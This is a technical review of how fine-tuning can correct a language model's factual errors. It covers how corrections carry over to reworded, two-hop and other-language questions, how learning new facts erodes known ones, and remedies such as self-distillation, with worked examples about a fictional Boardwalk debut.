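These scores all cover the 213 questions whose answers depend on the new fact. The middle rows matter most to someone who can only add examples, because they show that adding reasoning exercises may not help much. Practice questions mainly helped when the answer had appeared in the training text. If users are likely to ask who sang in the band that started at the Boardwalk, it is safest to add that question and its answer to the training set.

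New facts can fail to carry over to other questions even when no old facts compete with them. Shi also used an earlier test with invented people. After fine-tuning, Llama-3 answered 17% of the two-hop questions, compared with 49% after LEGIBLE and 67% when the question named the bridge entity.

LEGIBLE needs access to the model's internal states, which companies that sell fine-tuning as a service don't usually give. The evidence comes from a single preprint on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scoring was lenient, counting an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. Under stricter scoring, LEGIBLE's score fell to 45–53%, still much higher than the other methods' scores. The models also had to answer immediately, and writing out the steps first can recover some of the answers they miss.

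*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) examines what the training text must contain for a model to answer two-hop questions at all. The researchers trained small models from scratch on varied biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The pretraining text also included statements that combined two facts, such as when a person's friend was born, for one group of people but not for a second group. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the first group and tested them on questions about everyone else.

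Without any combined text, the models correctly answered 97% of simple, single-fact questions about the second group but only 1% of two-hop questions. With the best of nine formats for the combined text, they correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in the first group who were left out of fine-tuning. Two-hop accuracy for the second group stayed at 1–2% in every format, so the models had not learned a general skill of combining facts.

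Two-hop accuracy depended heavily on the form of the combined text. Suppose Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry. Sentences that named Thierry before giving his birthday left accuracy at 2%, while sentences that skipped his name raised it to 54%. The test question doesn't name him either, so the second kind of sentence gives direct practice for it. Combined text also left less room for the plain biographies, and in some formats the models then answered fewer than half of the simple questions about the second group.

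The experiments used small models, with at most 774 million parameters, and a completely artificial world. Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to combined text in pretraining is necessary, but Shi's results suggest a narrower conclusion. LEGIBLE got models to combine new facts without any two-hop examples, but those models had already been trained on a lot of text about the bridge entities. Exposure to combined text may be necessary when the training data contains only isolated facts about both people in the chain, which is rarely true of Oasis.

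Yang and colleagues found something similar for ordinary models. On QASC, a set of science questions that require combining two sentences, training Mistral-7B on 17 million science sentences barely changed its accuracy in physics (from 35.4% to 36.2%). Training on questions of the same kind raised it to 80.6%, although some of that gain came from practice with the multiple-choice format.

### Other languages

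A developer who corrects the Boardwalk answer in English might expect the Arabic answer to change too, since the fact is the same. Gaber and colleagues measured how much of a fact crosses over. They pretrained models on two languages and varied how often each of their invented facts appeared in each one, from never to 1,000 times. They then fitted the model's accuracy on each fact in language A to

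$$\text{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B,$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of documents about the fact in the two languages. The ratio $\beta_B / \beta_A$ gives the value of a document in the other language relative to one in the language of the question. For English and Arabic, averaged over both directions, it was 0.9%, so 1,000 foreign documents were worth about nine native ones. It was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for English and Arabic in a larger model with 7 billion parameters.

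To rule out grammar, script and culture as causes, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on English and a copy of English. The copy had the same words and sentences but a different number for every token, so the model started with no sign that the two versions of "company" were related. The ratio was −2.6%, which is indistinguishable from zero given the noise. Separate tokens were therefore enough to stop knowledge from carrying over between the two versions, even with everything else identical.

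The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the two copies of each word have to share a fairly large part of that list before facts carry over from one copy to the other. The ratio was 8.6% when the copies shared 20% of their numbers and 82.7% when they shared half. It was 78.6% when the copies started with identical numbers that could then change freely, so some of the numbers diverged again during training.

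For real languages, the researchers replaced each Arabic word with an English counterpart from a dictionary and kept the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the ratio from 0.9% to 12.6%, and doing the same with Russian raised it to 23.3%. With a shuffled dictionary that paired words at random, the Arabic figure fell to 3.0%, so the shared tokens must also have the same meaning. Most of the gap remains unexplained.

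These results all concern pretraining, so the exact ratios should not be used to predict the effects of fine-tuning a large commercial model. A French question containing "Oasis" and "Boardwalk" also shares those names with the English one, which an Arabic question may not. Still, the results give little reason to assume that an English correction will carry over to other languages. Translating the training examples into each language that users write in is cheap, and the correction needs to be tested separately in each one.

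### Questions about other subjects

Whether errors on neighbour questions can disappear along with the original one depends on whether the errors have anything in common.

Which band first played at which club is largely arbitrary, so a model can't work out one debut from others, just as it can't work out Adam Kalai's birthday from other people's. Debuts are not completely independent, though, because bands tend to start out near home. A model that learned many debuts could therefore make better guesses about a club in Manchester, but it would still often hallucinate if it stated those guesses with confidence.

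Correcting one arbitrary fact can make a model worse at answering similar questions. Shi tested neighbour questions that the models had previously answered correctly, such as another person's citizenship. After plain fine-tuning on one new fact, Qwen2.5 still answered 42% of them correctly, Qwen3 33% and Llama-3 26%. The models did better on unrelated facts, at 65–83%. The training was extreme, with 40 passes over seven sentences, and a mixed training set should do less harm. LEGIBLE, which explicitly trains the model to preserve three neighbouring facts, kept 46–66% of neighbour answers correct.

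Other errors come from a faulty rule. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will work out 52 − 37 as 25 and get many other subtractions wrong in the same way. *MalruleLib* (2026) follows a tradition in education research, going back to the 1970s, that treats many mathematical mistakes as consistent procedures with a small flaw. A teacher who corrects the procedure corrects all of those answers, including those to questions the pupil has not yet tried.

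Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, tested whether a language model can unlearn a false rule by training on its own correct answers. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to treat "at most 7" as "less than 7". A model with this rule counts two numbers in the list 3, 5, 7, 9 as at most 7, instead of three. Qwen3-4B then wrote its own practice tasks, tried each one eight times and trained on its answers that matched an answer key. After three rounds, the researchers tested it on 100 new questions where the rule gives the wrong answer.

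| Run | Before | Key containing the same mistake | No tasks about "at most" | Key from a model without the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly planted, run 1 | 3% | 0% | 2% | 58% |
| Strongly planted, run 2 | 3% | 1% | 2% | 28% |
| Weakly planted, run 1 | 5% | 2% | 4% | 23% |
| Weakly planted, run 2 | 5% | 3% | 4% | 29% |

The percentages are the share of questions answered correctly. The good key worked in all four runs, and the test questions had not appeared in training, so the model had learned something that applied to new lists. Three more rounds raised the first run to 88%. If the questions had been about arbitrary facts, no number of corrected examples could have taught the model to answer ones outside the training set.

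The model's new rule was still slightly wrong, however. Chauhan and colleagues also tested lists that did not contain the limit, such as 3, 5, 9 with a limit of 7. The original mistake doesn't change the answer for these lists, because "at most 7" and "less than 7" both give a count of two. After the correction, the model increasingly included the next number above the limit (here, 9), and 18–38% of its answers were too high. The practice tasks had almost never included such lists (4 of 10,924), so training did little to discourage the wrong rule.

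The same experiment had an earlier problem, which was starting the correction. The model trained only on tasks it solved in one to seven of eight attempts. Another planted mistake was counting "the k-th smallest" from zero, and the model made it so consistently that it almost never produced a right answer to train on. In one run, six rounds of training barely changed how often it made the mistake. A developer who writes the answers by hand avoids this problem.

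The experiment is limited because it comes from a small company and covers one model with 4 billion parameters. A rule planted by fine-tuning may also be easier to remove than one learned in pretraining, although the researchers did reduce two of the model's natural mistakes about the programming language Python, including the claim that Python always rounds 54.5 up to 55 (it rounds to the even number, 54). They did not teach the same model arbitrary facts for comparison, so the contrast with facts rests on separate studies.

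*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect from teaching a model an error instead of correcting one. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of a mathematical misconception also lowered its accuracy on problems where the misconception doesn't apply. Mixing correct examples into the training set fixed this. The training examples should therefore include cases just outside the rule's scope, whether the rule is true or false.

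To find out which kind of error the Boardwalk answer is, a developer can ask the model about 50 other clubs and read the wrong answers. If each one names a different band, the model is probably missing separate facts, and each fact needs its own examples. If the model answers The Smiths for every club in Manchester, the errors have a common source, and training on a few dozen of these clubs could make it give that answer less often for the rest. This would only teach the model not to answer The Smiths. The correct band for each club would still have to come from its earlier training or from new examples.

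### A test plan

The question sets below are ordered from most to least closely related to the trained sentence. Only the questions in the first row should appear in the training text.

| Question set | Example | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained wording | Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? | Oasis |
| New wording | Which famous group made its live debut at the Boardwalk? | Oasis |
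| Reversed | Where did Oasis play its first gig? | The Boardwalk |
| Two hops, ending in the fact | Where did the band that recorded *Definitely Maybe* play its first gig? | The Boardwalk |
| Two hops, passing through the fact | Who sang in the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk? | Liam Gallagher |
| Another language | The original question in Arabic | Oasis |
| Neighbour, right before training | The same question about another club | The same answer as before |
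| Neighbour, wrong before training | The same question about a third club | The right band, if the errors share a cause |

A model can sometimes answer a two-hop question correctly without using the corrected fact. "In which city did Oasis play its first gig?" has this problem because Oasis and The Smiths both come from Manchester. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) pairs each two-hop question with a separate question for each of its two facts. This design is worth copying, because if the model can't say who sang in Oasis, its failure on the two-hop question isn't evidence about the correction. The developer can also put the corrected fact in the prompt and ask again. Cohen and colleagues found that this beat editing the parameters, by 29 percentage points on average for LLaMA, so the resulting score is a rough estimate of the best to expect.

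One corrected fact is not enough to measure any of this. The 95% margin of error for a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent questions is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 30% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 50 questions, 6 with 200 and 3 with 800. Shi's interval for 213 questions at 30% was 24–36%, which is consistent with these margins. Ten wordings of each of 20 facts do not count as 200 independent questions, because wordings of the same fact tend to succeed or fail together. A good plan is to correct about 200 facts in one training run and write one question per fact for each question set.

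Some answers will change simply because the model has had more training, and this can be mistaken for a successful correction. The developer should therefore train a second copy of the model, the control, on the same number of examples in the same format about unrelated subjects, such as the lengths of rivers. In one of two runs in Chauhan and colleagues' experiment, the rounding mistake fell from 61% to 37% of answers in a control model that had trained on no tasks affected by it.

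Both models should answer the same questions so that the developer can compare them question by question. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, the corrected model gets 30 right that the control gets wrong, and the control gets 12 right that the corrected model gets wrong. The difference is 18 questions, or 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. If the developer treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the margin would be about 9 points at around 30% accuracy, which would leave the result in doubt.

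An evaluation should count right answers, repeats of the old wrong answer, new wrong answers and abstentions separately. Counting only how often the old error appears can mislead. In one of Chauhan and colleagues' control runs, answers that followed the "at most" mistake fell from 75% to 61%, but right answers stayed at about 4% because the model gave other wrong counts instead.

The whole comparison should be run at least three times with different random seeds, which change the order of the training examples, among other things. The 58% and 28% in the table of "at most" results came from the same planted model and method, and differed only in the seed. A single run can therefore make the method look much better or worse than it usually is, and the margin for 200 questions does not include this variation.

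## How new examples damage facts the model already knew

Training a model on a new fact can make it forget old ones. After such training, Shi's models lost more than half of their correct answers to neighbour questions. The loss is smaller with thousands of varied examples, but still substantial. Kaplan and colleagues call this loss factual forgetting and measure it with held-out facts, which the model knew before the new training and the training set leaves out.

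### Errors rise as the model learns new facts

Gekhman and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on 6,142 questions and answers about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or which label represents a musician. Every run used the same number of examples, and only the share of unknown facts (as classified by SLiCK) changed. The test questions were about other people and places, so the training set contained none of their answers. A drop in the score therefore meant that the model had started to get facts wrong that it used to know.

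The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half of the examples were unknown, the test score peaked at 43.0%, at a point where the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the training set it had learned every example, and its score had dropped to 38.8%. (Both scores are low partly because the model had never known the answers to a third of the test questions.)

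A simple formula fits the results from all of the runs well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. In a training set that is half unknown, learning all of the unknown examples subtracts 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which matches the drop from 43.0% to 38.8%.

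The formula shows only a correlation. But when Gekhman and colleagues trained a model without the unknown examples, the score stayed close to its peak even after 50 passes, so the unknown examples had caused the drop.

The damage also spread to seven kinds of fact that the training set didn't cover, although the coefficient for unknown examples was only −3.0 for these, compared with −8.3 for the kinds it did cover. For example, learning where some obscure places are located made the model slightly worse at naming a company's founder.

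One remedy is early stopping, which means ending training when the model's score on a separate set of questions peaks. This happened after five to ten passes, when the unknown examples had done almost no harm but the model had also learned very few of them. Early stopping therefore suits a developer who only wants to teach a question format, but it's much less useful to someone who added those examples to supply missing facts.

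Early stopping also fails if the model loses old facts before it learns new ones. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned them on biographies of new people. Accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the final drop in accuracy but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

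The different timing may be due to the training sets. PaLM 2-S was still learning the question format from known facts, which raised its score at first, while Zucchet and colleagues' models had no new format to learn. Either way, a developer should test held-out facts throughout training.

### Which known facts to include

Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one SLiCK category at a time, again with 6,142 examples in each set. The last two columns show the model's results on test questions from two of the categories after 50 passes.

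| Training examples | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown, 50 passes | MaybeKnown, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% | 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 36.6% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% | 61.7% |

The most useful examples were facts that the model got right after some prompts but not others. Training on these improved its recall of other facts of the same sort, with almost no loss of accuracy on the facts it got right most consistently. Training only on the most consistent facts did little to improve recall of the less consistent ones.

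Kaplan and colleagues found that training only on HighlyKnown facts, the ones the model knows best, lowered accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts outside the training set from about 15% to 4–5%. Training on a mixture of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts left it at about 14%. So if a developer adds known facts to a training set to protect the model's knowledge, HighlyKnown facts alone are a poor choice. A sample that includes many MaybeKnown facts is probably better.

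The imaginary Boardwalk fact is WeaklyKnown. Training on thousands of such facts for too long also reduced accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions, from 95.0% at the best stopping point to 73.5% (see table).

### Training with and without new facts

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with a cleaner measure of damage. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts about capitals, the locations of places, and the languages and countries of origin of creative works. The held-out facts were all HighlyKnown.

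Accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93% in the first one or two passes, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. When the training set contained only known facts, held-out accuracy stayed level and ended at about 96%, so the loss came from learning new facts and not from fine-tuning itself.

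Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B did somewhat better, ending at 85–86%, 11–12 points lower than after training on known facts alone. Every model lost more accuracy on facts it knew less securely. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell by about 21 points in the smallest model and 18–19 points in the other two. A test that uses only the best-known facts will therefore underestimate the damage.

These models have at most 8 billion parameters and don't write out their reasoning before answering. The size of the loss could be quite different in the largest current models, which may also recover some facts by reasoning.

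Kaplan and colleagues define hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Their measure doesn't count cases where the model used to say "I don't know" and now invents an answer. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that training erased the fact. They acknowledge that some of these facts may still be in the parameters, in which case the new training has made the model fail to recall them.

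### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. One is that the model learns to guess, because every unknown example rewards it for giving an answer it had no basis for. If so, unknown facts should do about the same harm whatever they are about. Another is that the parameters can hold only so many facts, so new ones push out old ones. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind.

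The remaining explanation is interference. The model may represent similar subjects in similar ways, so changing its answer for one also changes its answer for others. If so, the damage should depend on how much the new subjects resemble the old ones.

To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question and the training procedure were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned all the new facts in every run.

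The loss of held-out accuracy depended mainly on how the places were named. A million new facts with city-like names lowered accuracy by 39 points, while facts with random identifiers reduced it by 0–4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Changing the answers from countries to invented names or random labels made little difference, with losses of 38–41 points for city-like names and about 4 for identifiers.

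The researchers then made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two tokens of each city-like name with random ones. Before fine-tuning, they compared the model's internal representations of the invented names with those of real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities before training | Held-out accuracy lost |
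|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rises steadily with similarity, as it would if interference were the cause. This also fits Shi's finding that performance dropped more on neighbour questions than on unrelated ones.

The experiment is weaker evidence against limited capacity as a cause of damage in general. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits of information, so the answers to a million of these questions take under 8 million bits. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, so it was probably nowhere near full. Capacity is therefore an unlikely cause of the damage from 8,000 facts, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a vastly larger training set.

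A habit of guessing could also make the damage depend on similarity, which makes this explanation harder to rule out. A model could learn to guess about unfamiliar names that look like cities without learning to guess about identifiers. But the held-out questions were about places the model knew well, and a habit of guessing about unfamiliar names shouldn't affect those much.

Gekhman and colleagues preferred the habit explanation because the damage in their experiment spread to unrelated kinds of fact. Interference could account for some of that spread if the model represents the subjects of those facts similarly, but the experiment with invented names used only questions about which country a place is in, so it could not show whether interference spreads between kinds of fact. Both habit and interference may well contribute to the damage.

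### How one fact can overwrite another

Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect of similarity with a simplified model of memory. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a key $k_x$, which is the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each possible answer $y$, such as Italy, has a list $u_y$. The memory is a table of numbers $W$ that adds up one product for each stored fact:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top,$$

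where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for subject $x$. To answer a question about Milan, the model computes a score for each country,

$$s_y(\text{Milan}) = u_y^\top W k_{\text{Milan}},$$

and picks the highest. Milan's key matches itself best, so Italy gets a high score. Any other stored subject with a similar key also adds a little to the score of its own country.

Now train the model on the new fact that Bergadena is in Greece. The gradient with respect to the scores has the same form as in the Boardwalk example, and each score depends on $W$ through $u_y$ and Bergadena's key. A training step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the table by

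$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u})\, k_{\text{Bergadena}}^\top.$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the average of all the answer lists, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. To find out what this does to Milan, put $\Delta W$ in place of $W$ in the formula for the score:

$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \underbrace{\eta\; u_y^\top (u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u})}_{\text{push}} \times \underbrace{k_{\text{Bergadena}}^\top k_{\text{Milan}}}_{\text{overlap}}.$$

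The push depends on the answers, while the overlap depends only on how similar the two keys are. If the keys have nothing in common, the overlap is zero and Milan's scores don't change, however large the push is.

Suppose that for Milan, a model scores Italy 0.5 higher than Greece, and that training on a fact about a new place raises Greece by 1 relative to Italy for that place. If the new place's overlap with Milan is 0.7, Greece gains 0.7 on Italy for Milan and leads by 0.2, so the model's answer changes from Italy to Greece. If the new place is called "Loc_fcfb46ee" and the overlap is 0.1, Greece gains only 0.1 and Italy still leads by 0.4.

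With many new facts, the pushes go towards different countries and partly cancel out. Under some simplifying assumptions, Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance that the model forgets an old fact $h$ as

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \rho_{jh}^2.$$

Here $m_h$ is the lead of the right answer before the new training, $M$ is the number of new facts, $\rho_{jh}$ is the overlap between new fact $j$ and the old one, and $d$ is the length of the keys. The function $g$ falls as the number in the brackets rises. Forgetting therefore becomes more likely with more new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a larger lead. A smaller lead would explain why the new training damaged MaybeKnown facts more than HighlyKnown ones.

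The formula wrongly predicts which examples cause more forgetting if the measured similarities are used directly as overlaps. For a million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, $S_h$ would be at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 city-like names, it can't be more than 10,000, because no similarity is greater than 1. The identifiers should then have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names.

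One possible reason is that much of the measured similarity comes from features that all names share and that the model doesn't use to recall a country. Kaplan and colleagues describe their formula as qualitative and use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, but even those predictions seem to need a better measure of overlap.

The formula also assumes that the keys stay fixed, but the experiments suggest that they don't. Kaplan and colleagues tracked how much the representations of held-out places changed in a middle layer, measured as one minus cosine similarity. During the first pass, the change rose to about 5% with both kinds of name. It then stayed there with random identifiers but rose to about 11% with city-like names. New facts therefore seem to change both the representations of similar old subjects and what the model retrieves for them.

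### Whether attention is to blame

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, give a different explanation, that new facts reduce the model's attention to the subject of the question. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the birth year, death year, university and major of invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions. In each run, the questions about one of these attributes were all about people who were not in the earlier training. For people who were, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, and the model's attention to their names also fell.

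To test whether attention was the cause, Dang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the outputs of the attention layers. This greatly reduced the damage to the affected attribute and to a set of real facts. On the real facts, accuracy improved although the model's attention to the subject was even lower than before, so attention to the subject can't be the whole explanation.

Zucchet and colleagues found almost no change in attention patterns while their models were forgetting facts. They also reproduced the forgetting in a tiny network with no attention, which suggests that it happens in the MLPs.

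A result from Kaplan and colleagues fits this view. When they trained only the MLPs and froze everything else, held-out accuracy fell to 78.2%, almost the same as after training the whole model. This isn't conclusive, because each attention layer works on the output of the MLPs below it, so attention patterns can change even if the attention parameters don't.

Dang and colleagues' practical results are useful whichever explanation is right. They replaced between 5% and 100% of the examples for one attribute with unknown facts, and either kept or removed the remaining known examples for that attribute. Removing them did far more damage, even when there were few unknown facts. A few corrections about where bands first played could therefore do more harm if the training set has no other questions of that kind than if it also includes known facts about other bands' debuts.

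The order of the examples also mattered. Dang and colleagues used a training set that was 80% unknown facts and 20% known ones, and saved the known facts for the end, a method they call KnownPatch. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and was higher than when they shuffled the same examples together. Even 5% of known facts at the end helped. The method also protected kinds of fact that the final examples didn't cover. A developer who tries it should check that the model still recalls the new facts after the final stage.

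The wording of the questions also affected how far the damage spread. After training on unknown facts in one reasoning task, the model lost 25.6 points on that task. It lost 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and only 6.7 on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Questions worded like the new examples are therefore a good place to look for damage, even if they ask about something else.

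### Self-distillation and other remedies

Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy is self-distillation, which penalizes the model for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. Then they trained on known and unknown facts together with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\right).$$

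The first term is the usual next-token loss. The KL divergence is zero when the model and the saved copy give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\tau$ is a temperature applied to both sets of probabilities.

A model can learn a new answer even while the penalty pulls it back towards the old one. Suppose the saved copy gives The Smiths 0.60, Oasis 0.30 and The Stone Roses 0.10, and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are both 1. The combined loss is lowest when each probability is halfway between the copy's value and the training target, which gives The Smiths 0.30, Oasis 0.65 and The Stone Roses 0.05. Oasis is now the most probable answer, and The Smiths is still six times as probable as The Stone Roses.

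At these settings the right answer always ends up with a probability of at least 0.5, even if the copy gave it almost none. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.5 would lower that minimum to 0.4, and Kaplan and colleagues did find that the model then learned new facts more slowly. (Their main experiments used a $\tau$ of 0.5, which changes the exact probabilities.)

They compared self-distillation with methods that limit changes to the parameters. Weight decay pulls all parameters towards zero, and an L2 penalty pulls them towards their values in an earlier copy of the model. Elastic weight consolidation protects the parameters that seem most important for known facts. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of new ones. The table shows the best version of each.

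| Method | New facts learned | Held-out facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| L2 penalty | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

With self-distillation, accuracy on the held-out facts fell only about 2 points from its peak of 93%, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts. With a stronger form of elastic weight consolidation, the model kept 86.9% of the held-out facts but learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

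The memory formula may explain why penalties on the parameters do so little. The size of $\Delta W$ is the same whether or not the new subject resembles Milan, so limiting that size restricts harmless changes as much as harmful ones. Self-distillation limits changes in the answers instead. Applying the penalty only to the copy's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as using the whole vocabulary, but applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The protection seems to come from preserving the relative probabilities of plausible answers, such as the names of other countries.

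Training only the attention layers protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. The model still learned the question format, so freezing the rest of its parameters could suit a developer who wants to change the style of the answers, but it is no use for adding a missing fact. The method is less reliable in larger models, where training all of the attention parameters still caused forgetting and Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to a single part of the attention layers.

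Self-distillation requires control over the training loss, which a service that only accepts examples may not offer. Adding known facts to the training examples doesn't require that control. Saving some of those facts for the end doesn't either, as long as the service keeps the examples in order.

Other methods restrict or reshape the updates. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that updating only selected entries in a model's memory let it learn more single facts with less damage on two general tests. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) presents two methods for keeping new facts from turning up in unrelated contexts. One rewrites the training text, and the other discards some of the parameter updates. They reduced the unwanted spread by 50–95%.

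### A test on ordinary instructions

Most fine-tuning sets aren't lists of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Another model compared the trained model's responses to 200 instructions with reference responses. The researchers measured forgetting with 229 questions about facts that the trained model had known well.

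| Training | Responses preferred to the reference | Held-out facts right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Kaplan and colleagues report a loss of 7.4 points for ordinary fine-tuning, but they measure it from the highest score in any run, 86.9%. Compared with the untrained model, the loss is 2.5 points, or about six questions. Self-distillation outscores ordinary fine-tuning by about 13 questions. The two methods' preference scores are too close to separate, since the untrained model's score varied between 37.8% and 39.8% across three measurements.

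Ordinary fine-tuning reached the highest score, 86.9%, after three of its five passes. The score fell to 80.3% after the fourth pass, which Kaplan and colleagues chose for comparing the responses because the responses were best then. A developer who stopped training there would still have ended up with most of the damage to facts the model already knew.

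## Training on the wrong answer itself

A developer who collects hallucinations has the model's wrong answers as well as the questions, and can train on both. They can use the wrong answer "The Smiths" as a negative example, pair it with the correct answer "Oasis" in preference training, or add ordinary text stating that The Smiths did not play their first gig at the Boardwalk. These methods are most tempting when the model has learned a falsehood.

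### Lowering the probability of the wrong answer

A negative example reverses the usual training step, making the given answer less probable. The wrong answer's score falls, and every other answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability.

This can go wrong if the probabilities of the other two bands in the imaginary Boardwalk model are swapped, so that The Smiths has 0.60, The Stone Roses 0.30 and Oasis 0.10. A step of size one then lowers the score for The Smiths by 0.40 and raises the scores for The Stone Roses by 0.30 and Oasis by only 0.10.

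| Answer | Before | After one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Smiths | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| The Stone Roses | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Oasis | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The first training step lowers the probability of The Smiths by 0.16, and 0.14 of that goes to The Stone Roses. After three steps, the model almost never names The Smiths, but it now confidently names another wrong band, and the probability of Oasis has returned to its starting value.

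Training on a negative example also has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. Training can keep lowering the wrong answer's probability long after the model has stopped giving that answer.

### Pairing the wrong answer with the right one

The preference method that most of the studies below use is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023. For a question $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, its loss is

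$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The margin $m$ measures how much more the model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one than the copy does. It starts at zero, and the loss falls as it grows. Each pair's weight in the gradient also shrinks as $m$ grows, which limits how far training moves the model. A larger $\beta$ makes this weight shrink sooner.

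If each answer is a single token, $m$ depends only on the difference between the two scores. With $\beta$ at 1, a step of size 1 raises the score for Oasis by 0.5, lowers the score for The Smiths by 0.5 and doesn't change the score for The Stone Roses.

| Training example, one step | The Smiths | The Stone Roses | Oasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| The Smiths as a negative example | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
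| Oasis preferred to The Smiths | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Oasis as an ordinary right answer | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The pair does better than the negative example alone, but the ordinary example does best. Step sizes in the two methods aren't strictly comparable, so the exact figures for Oasis matter less than the change in probability for The Stone Roses. An ordinary example lowers the probability of every wrong answer. The pair includes only one wrong answer, and some of the probability removed from it at first goes to the others.

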